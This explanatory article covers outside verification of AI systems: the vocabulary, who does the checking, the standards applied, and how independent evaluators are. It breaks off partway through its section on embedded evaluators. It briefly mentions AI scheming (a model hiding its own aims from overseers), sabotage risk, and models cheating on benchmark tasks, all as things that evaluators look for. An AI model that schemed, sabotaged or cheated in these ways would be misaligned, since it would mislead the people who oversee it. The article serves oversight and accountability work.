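# Third-party verification of AI systems: who checks them and against which standards

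## What it means for a third party to verify an AI system

In third-party verification of an AI system, a body outside the company that developed it checks a claim about the system or the company's practices. The outside body may run tests, read internal documents or interview staff, and then reports what it found. Accounting firms have long audited financial statements, and independent laboratories have long tested electrical goods, but the practice is young in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems still receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

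The usual alternative is for developers to check their own systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria, found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in only 30, with some provisions counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Brundage and colleagues argue that self-assessment falls short because a developer that wants to release a product has an interest in judging it safe, and because its staff may share blind spots. Publishing more information would not fully solve these problems, because much of the relevant evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason, and takes expertise to interpret.

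### First, second and third parties

The terms come from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that products, processes and organisations meet stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this practice, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. In a first-party check, the organisation that provides the thing examines it, as when a developer tests its own model before release. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the thing, as when a bank tries out a model before licensing it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, like a research non-profit that neither built the model nor plans to buy it.

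Someone who works for a different company is not necessarily a third party. If a developer hires a consultant to carry out an internal audit and controls the work, the standard still counts the audit as first-party. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Whether a fee amounts to control is harder to decide and depends on the conditions attached to it. The standard lists regulators that enforce product law on behalf of consumers as examples of second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely and generally call government testing institutes third parties.

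### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Company announcements tend to use these four words as if they were interchangeable, but they promise different things.

An evaluation measures something about an AI system. The non-profit METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. This estimate alone does not establish whether the model meets any requirement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, likewise explains that tests in general can provide the basis for a formal statement that a product conforms, but do not include that statement.

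Verifying an AI system means checking whether a specific claim about it is true. For example, a checker might compare a developer's stated figure for the computing power used to train a model with the company's computing logs. ISO/IEC defines verification more narrowly than everyday usage in AI does, limiting it to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. It uses "validation" for checking whether claims about an intended future use are plausible. Under these definitions, a checker would verify the claim "the model scored below our danger threshold in March" but validate the claim "the model will be safe in hospitals." Writers on AI seldom make this distinction, though a checker can be much more certain about past results than about future use.

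An audit has a wider scope, covering an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims. The auditor judges whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. An early example in AI is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's method, its test results, descriptions of its safeguards and information about how it deployed the models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit gives.

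Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy-efficiency label, relies on independent certifiers. Under the standard, the same statement from the manufacturer is a declaration. In accreditation, one level above certification, an authority confirms that the certifier or laboratory is competent to do its job.

So an evaluation can be used in each of the other three, but it is not the same as any of them. A developer that publishes an outside group's test score has published evidence, but somebody still has to connect that score to a claim.

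### Benchmarks, coding agents and harnesses

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. In Terminal-Bench, a typical benchmark, the system attempts each task by typing commands into a computer terminal inside an isolated environment, and its score is the percentage of tasks it completes.

The systems that take such tests are often coding agents. A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages, corrects the program and runs it again, perhaps over dozens of steps. This requires other software, called the harness or in some papers the scaffold, to pass the model's commands to a computer, return the output and decide when to stop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a coding agent as a model plus a harness, and includes in the harness the model's standing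 instructions, the tools it can call, the format of the results it receives, and the rules for trimming the conversation when it grows too long.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three harnesses that differ in substance. Goose gives the model a listing of the project's files before work begins. OpenCode loads nothing in advance, so the model has to explore by calling tools. OpenHands-SDK hands parts of the job to sub-agents, retries after failures and adds explicit checking steps. A benchmark score therefore measures the combination of model, harness and test environment, although people usually credit it to the model, as *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, points out. On one public terminal benchmark, the same model scores 52.1% under one harness and 57.8% under another, so a report that names only the model omits part of what was tested.

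### A sentence with six slots

A full account of an outside check fits in one sentence: **checker X examined claim C about system S against standard T, with access A, and found R.** This template is useful mainly for spotting what an account leaves out.

The statement "our model was independently tested" may well be true, but it is incomplete. "Independently" refers only vaguely to the verifier (X), "our model" refers only vaguely to the system (S), and the other four slots are blank.

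If the checker is not named, readers cannot look into its competence or interests, or ask it whether the developer's summary is fair. The "independent" tester might be a contractor working under the developer's direction, which would make the test first-party. Brundage and colleagues report that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind often does not name its evaluators.

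When the claim, C, is missing, readers will probably assume it is "the model is safe". The testers may only have looked at whether the model can help with cyberattacks, which is little evidence of how it talks to a teenager in distress. A claim can also be too weak to be worth checking. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor could confirm that, but nobody would be better off. Brundage and colleagues think vague claims are partly why outside work on AI has so far been more measurement than verification.

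"Our model" is a poor description of S because models change. A developer may update one halfway through the testing period, or a provider may substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling the testers. The description of a coding agent also needs to specify its harness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would limit every finding to a recorded version, with its permitted uses, its operating conditions and whatever the checker left out. It would also tie each finding to a particular use. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check.

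Unless someone defines beforehand what would count as failing a test, people can mistake "tested" for "approved". A standard can also be too narrow for the claim it is meant to support. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. In AI, the criteria for passing are often implicit and vary from one checker to another.

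The more access evaluators have to an AI system, the more confidence a clean result justifies. Most outside evaluators can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much like an ordinary customer, and they typically have a few weeks at most and often only days. A serious fault they find is real however little they saw, but if they find none, the model may be sound or they may have run out of time.

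R, the result, is also missing, so "tested" does not mean "passed". Even when a result is published, the developer may have reviewed it first. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit publications for the company's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on what an assessor finds. Both assurances may hold, but a reader who sees only approved publications cannot tell whether anything was withheld. Kalkar and colleagues regard this as part of a broader imbalance in which developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees.

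The external review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, fills most of the slots. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to a "High" level of biological or cyber capability, as defined in the company's own risk policy. It ran the retraining experiments itself and asked outsiders to review them. Here C is OpenAI's estimate of the worst case, S is gpt-oss after hostile retraining, and T is the "High" threshold. For A, the reviewers received records of the test runs and details of the method over several weeks, but did not repeat the experiments, which needed infrastructure that few groups outside the large developers have. R was a set of recommendations. OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for declining others. OpenAI identifies X only as "third party assessors" in its post. The outsiders therefore criticised and improved the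 method but did not measure the danger themselves.

### Who the checkers are

The non-profit evaluators are small research organisations with different specialities. METR measures models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people overseeing it. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them.

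Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do comparable work with public money. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that the developers then fixed.

Benchmark keepers write the tasks, keep some secret and publish scores. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and interactive games. These organizations mostly measure what a system can do, and much less often check whether a company keeps its promises.

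Commercial evaluators and auditors often sell their services to the developers themselves. Irregular, a security company, assessed the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Larger firms are also entering the field. In 2026, Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

Certification bodies are the most familiar kind of checker in other fields but so far the least prominent in AI. They assess a product or an organisation's management procedures against a written standard and issue a certificate. An accreditation body usually oversees them. In 2026 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own regulator, set up a certification scheme that covers AI.

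### What developers ask outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, not all of which are verification.

One kind of third-party verification is confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own work, as in the gpt-oss review. The outsider might rerun the tests, which is most useful when a model scored just under a danger threshold, or ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal very little about the ability to make a weapon. The outsider might also check the whole argument, from the test results to the decision to release, for weak inferences.

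The Forum classes testing with methods other than the developer's under robustness. METR and Apollo Research use their own tasks and techniques, and adversarial testers try to break a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Such testing can catch a mistake built into the developer's approach, which a faithful rerun of the developer's tests would reproduce. The Forum adds that sufficiently independent staff inside the developer could do some of this open-ended work. That may be good practice, but it is a first-party check under ISO/IEC's definitions.

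Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or labour that it lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology specialists try out their own scenarios on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, and score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used their scores in its own assessment. The specialists probably made the result better informed, and OpenAI lists their work among its third-party assessments. But when the developer sets the questions and draws the conclusion, it is still checking its own system. The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests or adding capacity.

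## Naming the standard that a system is checked against

Suppose an outside group reports that a model completed 54% of a set of hacking tasks. To tell whether that score is worrying, a reader needs to know what score would have been too high, who set that limit, and whether other experts would accept how the group ran the test. The answers should be in the standard, the written criteria a checker uses to judge a claim.

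Standards bodies use the word "standard" more narrowly. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, gives ISO's definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. NIST distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that it and other agencies issue. Many of the documents AI checkers work from don't meet this definition, including government drafts, company policies, and a guide that national institutes agreed among themselves.

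A check can still use any of these as its criteria, but they specify different things. An outcome standard specifies how safe a system has to be, a method standard specifies how to measure that safety, and a management-system standard specifies how the organisation has to run itself. A developer's own safety framework specifies only what the developer has chosen to commit to.

### Outcome standards

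Car-safety rules limit the forces on a crash-test dummy and let the manufacturer decide how to meet the limit. An outcome standard for AI would work the same way. For example, it might require that a model with its safeguards switched on give usable help with making a nerve agent in fewer than 1% (an invented figure) of attempts by people trained to extract it.

Governments have so far done more to decide who should write such standards than to write them. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the draft would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, set safety outcomes for the most powerful models and license private independent verification organizations (IVOs) to test against them. In May, Connecticut authorised a similar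 voluntary pilot, with the state setting the outcomes. Fathom has spent two years developing the IVO model and openly argues for it. Its description covers who would choose the safety levels but gives no example of one.

A system that passes an outcome standard has met a limit set by someone other than its developer, at least in the version and conditions that the checker tested. Passing is not evidence about harms the standard leaves out, and the limit may be too lax.

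A limit also needs a rule for how sure the checker has to be. Suppose a checker testing against the 1% limit above makes 100 attempts and gets no usable help. A model that gives such help 1% of the time would produce the same clean record in about 37% of such tests (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To bring that chance down to 5%, the checker needs about 300 clean attempts. If the limit were one in 10,000, the checker would need about 30,000. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a real attacker learns from failures, so they are probably too optimistic. Two competent checkers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model if an outcome standard names a level but no method.

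### Method standards

A method standard specifies how to run a test but not what score is acceptable. CAISI, which is part of NIST, released a draft of one, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers automatically scored benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes three parts: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its experience of testing models with American developers, and wrote the draft for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including third parties.

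The draft is voluntary, and some of its content was unsettled when it came out. CAISI asked readers which of the practices already count as best practice and which are only emerging. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even so, other bodies are already building on the draft.

The most important of these is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document is aimed particularly at third-party evaluators, mostly those who use existing benchmarks. Its agreement with the NIST draft is weaker evidence than it would be if the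 two were independent, because the same people shaped both. NIST (2026) reported that when members discussed best practice in San Diego in December 2025, their preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

The Network asks evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, for example a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for a benchmark that measures it. They should read some of the questions where they can, and check whether the questions are too easy to separate strong models and whether they may have been in the model's training data. Next they set the protocol, the full set of procedures for putting questions to the model and scoring its answers. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do, because a badly suited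 prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

An evaluator who tries forty prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score has partly selected for luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for early exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run. With 200 questions, that could mean 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the reported score. But a score of 50% on 45 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share of it.

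Evaluators should then start with small trial runs and compare the results with published scores, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. They should keep complete logs, record the model version, provider, code and settings, and read transcripts for signs that the model misunderstood the task or found a way to cheat. If another language model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. The final report should give a margin of error.

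The document does not explain how to build a new benchmark or interpret results. It also excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and evaluations of agents. The Network says that many of its practices apply to agents too, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, the design of the harness and the isolated environment in which the agent works. It refers evaluators to other sources for these questions, including NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR. If a company says that somebody tested its coding agent "in line with international best practice", the reader should ask which document the company means. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network's next round of work will give agents particular attention.

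The Network also leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should put first, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. According to UK AISI's summary, the French member institute suggests that these evaluators first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look.

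Conforming to a method standard makes an evaluation's score more credible, but it does not show that the model is safe. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and find that the model is dangerous. Much of the guidance also lists things evaluators "should consider", which nobody can clearly fail to do. Anyone who wants to hold an evaluator to the guidance would do better to write particular steps into the contract, such as the unseen question set and the complete logs.

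NIST is also preparing a more general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). This is part of a pilot project in which the agency writes a "zero draft", a thorough proposal, and hands it to the formal standards system. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the agency will submit the text to the committee that represents the United States at the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee takes it up, the usual consensus process begins, and from then on NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

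The testing standard is still at an early stage. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, offered only an outline, although the companion draft on public documentation had reached a full text that month. In the slides for *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads the agency's AI standards and guidelines group, also told an audience that staff were still working on concrete text. NIST plans a framework for choosing and combining test methods, which it considers to be changing too fast to standardise, so even the finished version will not tell an evaluator which test to run.

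A developer and a checker could sign an agreement for "verification" and expect different work, because two ISO vocabularies define the term differently. In the outline, NIST takes its definitions from ISO 9000, a quality-management vocabulary, in which verification means checking that a product meets its specification and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. In ISO's conformity-assessment vocabulary, verification applies to claims about past results and validation to claims about future use.

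NIST published two more drafts in the second half of 2026. The TEVV-Athlon Framework, released in August, is a four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which an executive order now directs federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With so many drafts in circulation, a checker who cites a NIST document should give its number, date and status.

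### Management-system standards

Some standards apply to the organisation and involve no test of a model. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company has for handling the risks of the AI it builds or uses. The company must assess those risks and the possible effects on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certification body then reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. If the company passes, it receives a certificate, normally for three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

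ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, applies to the certification bodies. It covers matters such as what their auditors must know about AI, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. It is not meant for groups that test models. A separate standard, AEF-1, covers the independence of those groups.

A certificate is decent evidence that the company had the required procedures and followed them in the cases the auditor sampled. That is useful because if a company cannot say who approved a release, or on what evidence, an outsider will struggle to check anything else about it.

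An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies may tolerate very different dangers. The certificate's scope may include a customer-service product but leave out the team that trains the models. A developer may also release several generations of models before its three-year certificate expires. The yearly audits can confirm that the company put each new model through its procedure, but not that the procedure would catch a new kind of danger.

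### The developer's own safety framework

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The outside review of gpt-oss used the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its standard. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which puts relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework into a public form suited to particular regulatory obligations. A checker who reports that OpenAI "follows its framework" would therefore have to specify which of the two they mean.

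*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent outside party assess whether a company is complying with such a document. The paper argues that reviews would make companies more likely to keep to their frameworks, and would give some assurance to people inside and outside the company who currently find it hard to tell. It also lists costs. A reviewer who sees confidential material is a security risk, the review takes money and staff time, and a bad finding can damage the company's reputation. The paper suggests that practices from other industries could reduce these problems in part. (The last of them is arguably what gives a review its force.)

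A company that wants a review must decide who will conduct it, what the reviewer may see, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings will affect development and release, and when the review will take place. The paper sketches a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each decision.

How hard it is to assess compliance depends heavily on how the company worded its framework. A reviewer can easily check "We will test every new model for biological risk before release" by comparing the dates in the test logs with the release date. "We will apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" is much harder to check, because the reviewer must either accept the company's view of what is proportionate or apply an outside standard, which would make the review more than a compliance review.

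A review that finishes before a release can delay it if the company has agreed to that in advance, while a review six months after the release can only record what went wrong, which may improve the next one.

A pass shows that the company kept its commitments, which outsiders have few other ways to establish. It doesn't show whether those commitments were adequate. A failure also needs careful reading, because it could mean that the company missed a paperwork deadline or that it released a model its own rules required it to hold back.

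### An example: two passes and no outside limit

Larkspur, an imaginary developer, sells a coding agent and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under its safety framework, it tests each new agent on 50 hacking tasks and withholds the agent from release if it completes 60% or more. The latest agent completes 27, or 54%. An outside reviewer confirms that Larkspur ran the test before the release, counted correctly and obtained approval from its safety board. Larkspur then truthfully announces that independent experts have audited its safety processes.

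Now suppose the board raised the limit from 50% to 60% a month before the release, and the agent would have failed under the old limit. The certification auditor checks how Larkspur manages changes and finds a record that the right people approved this one. The compliance reviewer applies the framework in force on the day of release, and the agent meets it. A conscientious reviewer would mention the change in the report. But neither checker has to decide whether 60% is a sensible limit, and both can pass Larkspur without doing a bad job.

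A method standard would have exposed a different weakness. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, the agent's underlying success rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 67%, at the usual 95% confidence level. So the test shows neither that the agent is under the new limit of 60% nor that it is over the old limit of 50%. An evaluator who followed the Network's advice on reporting uncertainty would have had to print that range beside the score, and Larkspur's board might have asked for more tasks.

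An outside body with an outcome standard would have set the limit instead of Larkspur. If it had set the limit at 50% and required the whole plausible range to fall below it, the agent could have completed at most about 18 of the 50 tasks and still passed. An agent that passed might still be dangerous, but someone who did not stand to profit from the release would have chosen the limit.

A customer reading Larkspur's announcement can conclude that the company has working procedures and followed the version of its framework in force on the day of release. But nobody outside Larkspur has judged whether the agent is safe enough to sell.

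### The Appia Foundation and the reuse of evidence

International standards tend to use broad terms, but an assessor deciding whether a company "assessed its risks" needs to know what to look for. On 17 June the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, announced a new body, the Appia Foundation, to address this. Appia will write public specifications that turn existing standards and frameworks into criteria assessors can apply to models, applications and processes.

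The specifications have two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what an organisation or component has to satisfy, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how to check it. Both layers consist of modules, so a company can deal only with those that fit its role and the regulations that apply to it.

Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence along the supply chain. Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening tool on another company's model. If the developer has already shown that the model conforms to the relevant modules, the bank can reuse that evidence and have an assessor examine only what the bank added. Without an arrangement like this, a thousand companies that build on one model might each have to pay for an examination of it, and few could get the access to do it properly.

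Whether the bank can reuse evidence depends on what the evidence is about. A record of who could reach the model's weights, or of what the developer documented about its training data, means much the same to the bank as to anyone else. Evidence about behaviour is harder to reuse. The same model scores differently under different harnesses, and NIST warns in its outline for the testing standard that components which work well in one evaluation may not do so in deployment, where people use them differently. NIST adds that assessors often cannot break an AI system into parts, test each part and then trust the whole. A developer's finding that its model treats applicants evenly in a test conversation would be weak evidence about the bank's tool, which has its own instructions and customers. Appia's announcement promises "clear boundaries of accountability" between suppliers and users, and the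 scheme's usefulness will depend a good deal on where the specifications draw those boundaries.

Who writes the criteria also matters. Appia's thirteen initial members are all companies, and they include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which sell the kind of systems that assessors will judge. Such companies have a reason to prefer criteria they already meet. They could write criteria like these even in good faith, because engineers naturally write down what they know how to do.

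The Linux Foundation answers that Appia is vendor-neutral, works in the open and builds on existing international standards. OpenAI, a co-founder, says Appia's specifications will help third parties check conformity and help national institutions trust one another's work. It also helps that the members have different interests. Mastercard mostly needs to know whether the AI in its business can be trusted. Armilla AI speaks for insurers, who lose money if lax criteria lead them to underprice a risk. Developers also know things about frontier models that nobody else does, and they already take part in formal standards work. OpenAI, for instance, participates in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.

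These answers are reasonable, but openness lets outsiders see weak criteria without letting them change those criteria. The launch announcement does not cover how members vote or whether groups that represent the public will have a say. A practical test will be whether any founding member's product ever fails an Appia assessment.

### Whether government should fix outcomes or methods

If assessors begin to use industry specifications that contain pass marks, those specifications will determine how safe is safe enough, even if nobody intended them to. This is one reason people disagree about what government should write. Fathom compares three American proposals from 2026: the Great American AI Act, a framework from Anthropic and a blueprint from OpenAI. In Fathom's reading, the first two would have CAISI set the safety outcomes, while OpenAI's would have it set only the audit methodology.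 Fathom prefers outcomes because they define what "safe enough" means as well as how to measure it.

Fathom has an interest in the result, so anyone who relies on its comparison should check it against the three texts. OpenAI's summary of its blueprint is consistent with the description. It calls for a stronger CAISI that evaluates frontier systems and supports independent assessors, and for national institutions that "establish shared methods" and recognise trusted evidence. It does not mention a government limit on acceptable risk, but it is only a few sentences long and does not reject such a limit either.

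Larkspur roughly illustrates the case for having government set outcomes. If government sets only the method, the developer still chooses the limit, and an honest audit may simply confirm that a dangerous product met a loose limit. Competition could make this worse when developers can choose among several private checkers, because the checkers may be tempted to attract business by being lenient. A common outcome gives them less room to do that.

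On the other side, government may not know enough to set good limits. Much of the support for this view comes from NIST's outline, though NIST was not writing about this dispute. Some requirements are hard to turn into anything testable, results for AI systems are often probabilities, and a result can go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. An agency that set a numerical limit today might pick the wrong quantity, and developers would then work towards that number while the real danger grew elsewhere. A legal limit is also slow to change. Fathom quotes Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, who wants governance to be "fluid" and "dynamic", which is hard to combine with a fixed threshold.

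These are good reasons to be cautious about numbers, but not to leave the limits to developers. Companies already set thresholds in their safety frameworks using the same uncertain science. If that science is too weak for a public agency to set a threshold, it is hardly strong enough for a company that wants to release the product. A company can, however, correct a bad threshold in weeks. An agency could get some of that flexibility by defining the required outcome in words and keeping the figures in guidance that it revises often.

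Fixing outcomes would not remove the need for methods, though. Fathom wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools, and as the nerve-agent example showed, checkers who apply the same limit with different methods can disagree about what passes. Outcomes and methods might be developed together in areas such as biological misuse. The required outcome could be that a model does not make a novice meaningfully more able to produce a pathogen. An evaluator would check this with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. NIST took up this kind of measurement in its November draft. Somebody would still have to decide how much extra ability counts as meaningful, since that can't be settled by a guide to method.

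Buyers can set their own standard without waiting for any of this. A hospital group that wants a coding agent can put its own limit in the contract, name the method document by version and date, and state how large a margin of error it will accept. It can also ask the evaluator to write down and approve its experiment plan before starting work with the model, which the Network calls preregistration. If the agent then misses the limit, the supplier will find it harder to argue that the limit was never serious.

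## Establishing who did the check and how independent they were

A buyer who has put a safety limit in a contract still has to decide whether to trust whoever tests against it, because no standard settles every decision a checker makes. The checker has to choose when to stop looking for a fault and how strongly to word a doubtful finding. A checker who wants to keep the developer's goodwill can stop early and word the finding mildly without breaking a rule. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, but they can often find out what reasons the checker had to favor the developer.

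### Seven questions about the checker

The order below runs roughly from facts on the public record to terms that only the contract may contain.

1. Which legal entity did the work? One organisation may sign the agreement while another does the testing, and a conflict of interest at either one counts. Accenture signed the agreement to evaluate Anthropic's models, for instance, but Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought, leads the work.
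2. Who chose it? This covers the individual staff as well as the organisation. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the power in many cases to approve each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
3. Who paid? If the answer is a donor, the next thing to ask is whether the donor owns shares in an AI company.
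4. What other business does the checker have with the developer? Consulting work, investments and job offers to the checker's staff all belong here.
5. Who held the pen? When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. METR disclosed the arrangement, so readers can allow for it.
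6. Who could redact, and on what grounds? In terms quoted by Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to take out confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect what it concluded.
7. What happens to the checker after a bad finding? Losing the fee is the obvious risk. A small research group may worry more about whether the developer will let it see the next model.

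A poor answer to one of these does not make a finding false. It mainly weakens good news. If a checker that depends on a developer reports a serious fault, the report is, if anything, more believable, because the checker had a reason to keep quiet. The same checker's clean result deserves less weight than it would from someone with nothing to lose. (For a checker with ties to a competitor, the reverse holds.)

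### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has turned some of these questions into a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist and dates it to 4 December 2025.

The critic Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through the clauses on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 sets the condition that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator," which is close to ISO/IEC's idea of a third party. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, with numbered prompts for particular kinds. Prompt 2.4(3) covers equity stakes, including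 any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and 2.4(5) covers anyone working on the evaluation who simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Control by the developer violates AEF-1, but an evaluator with other conflicts of interest can still meet the standard by disclosing them. Disclosure is a reasonable approach in a field with few experts, many of whom have worked for a developer. However, readers can learn very little from the phrase "conducted under AEF-1" until they have read the disclosures.

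Bak-Coleman thinks the prompts miss the conflicts that matter most. The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist recorded "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties as well, and PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. He also notes that section 2.2 covers control by the developer but not by its rivals, so an evaluator controlled by OpenAI could in principle assess Anthropic. The closest real example he gives is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman accepts that the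 public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

His point about timing is hard to rebut, and adding one sentence to the checklist would fix the problem. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because the general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict, which on a fair reading includes a pending job offer. In the METR case, his evidence for the job talks comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so readers could learn about them there even though the checklist answer did not reveal them. This is a good reason to read the whole disclosure section and not just the yes-or-no answers.

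Disclosure also leaves the conflicted person in place. Bak-Coleman cites a rule that two American heart associations use for their guideline panels, which lets members with a relevant company tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Similarly, an evaluator could let a colleague run tests but not write the conclusions if that colleague is talking to the developer about a job.

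The Forum names three early adopters. Transluce used AEF-1 for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, refers to it in its principles. Each evaluator applies the standard to itself, so the result is a declaration, not a certification.

### The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators

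On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outside checkers who work inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions for such work to be credible.

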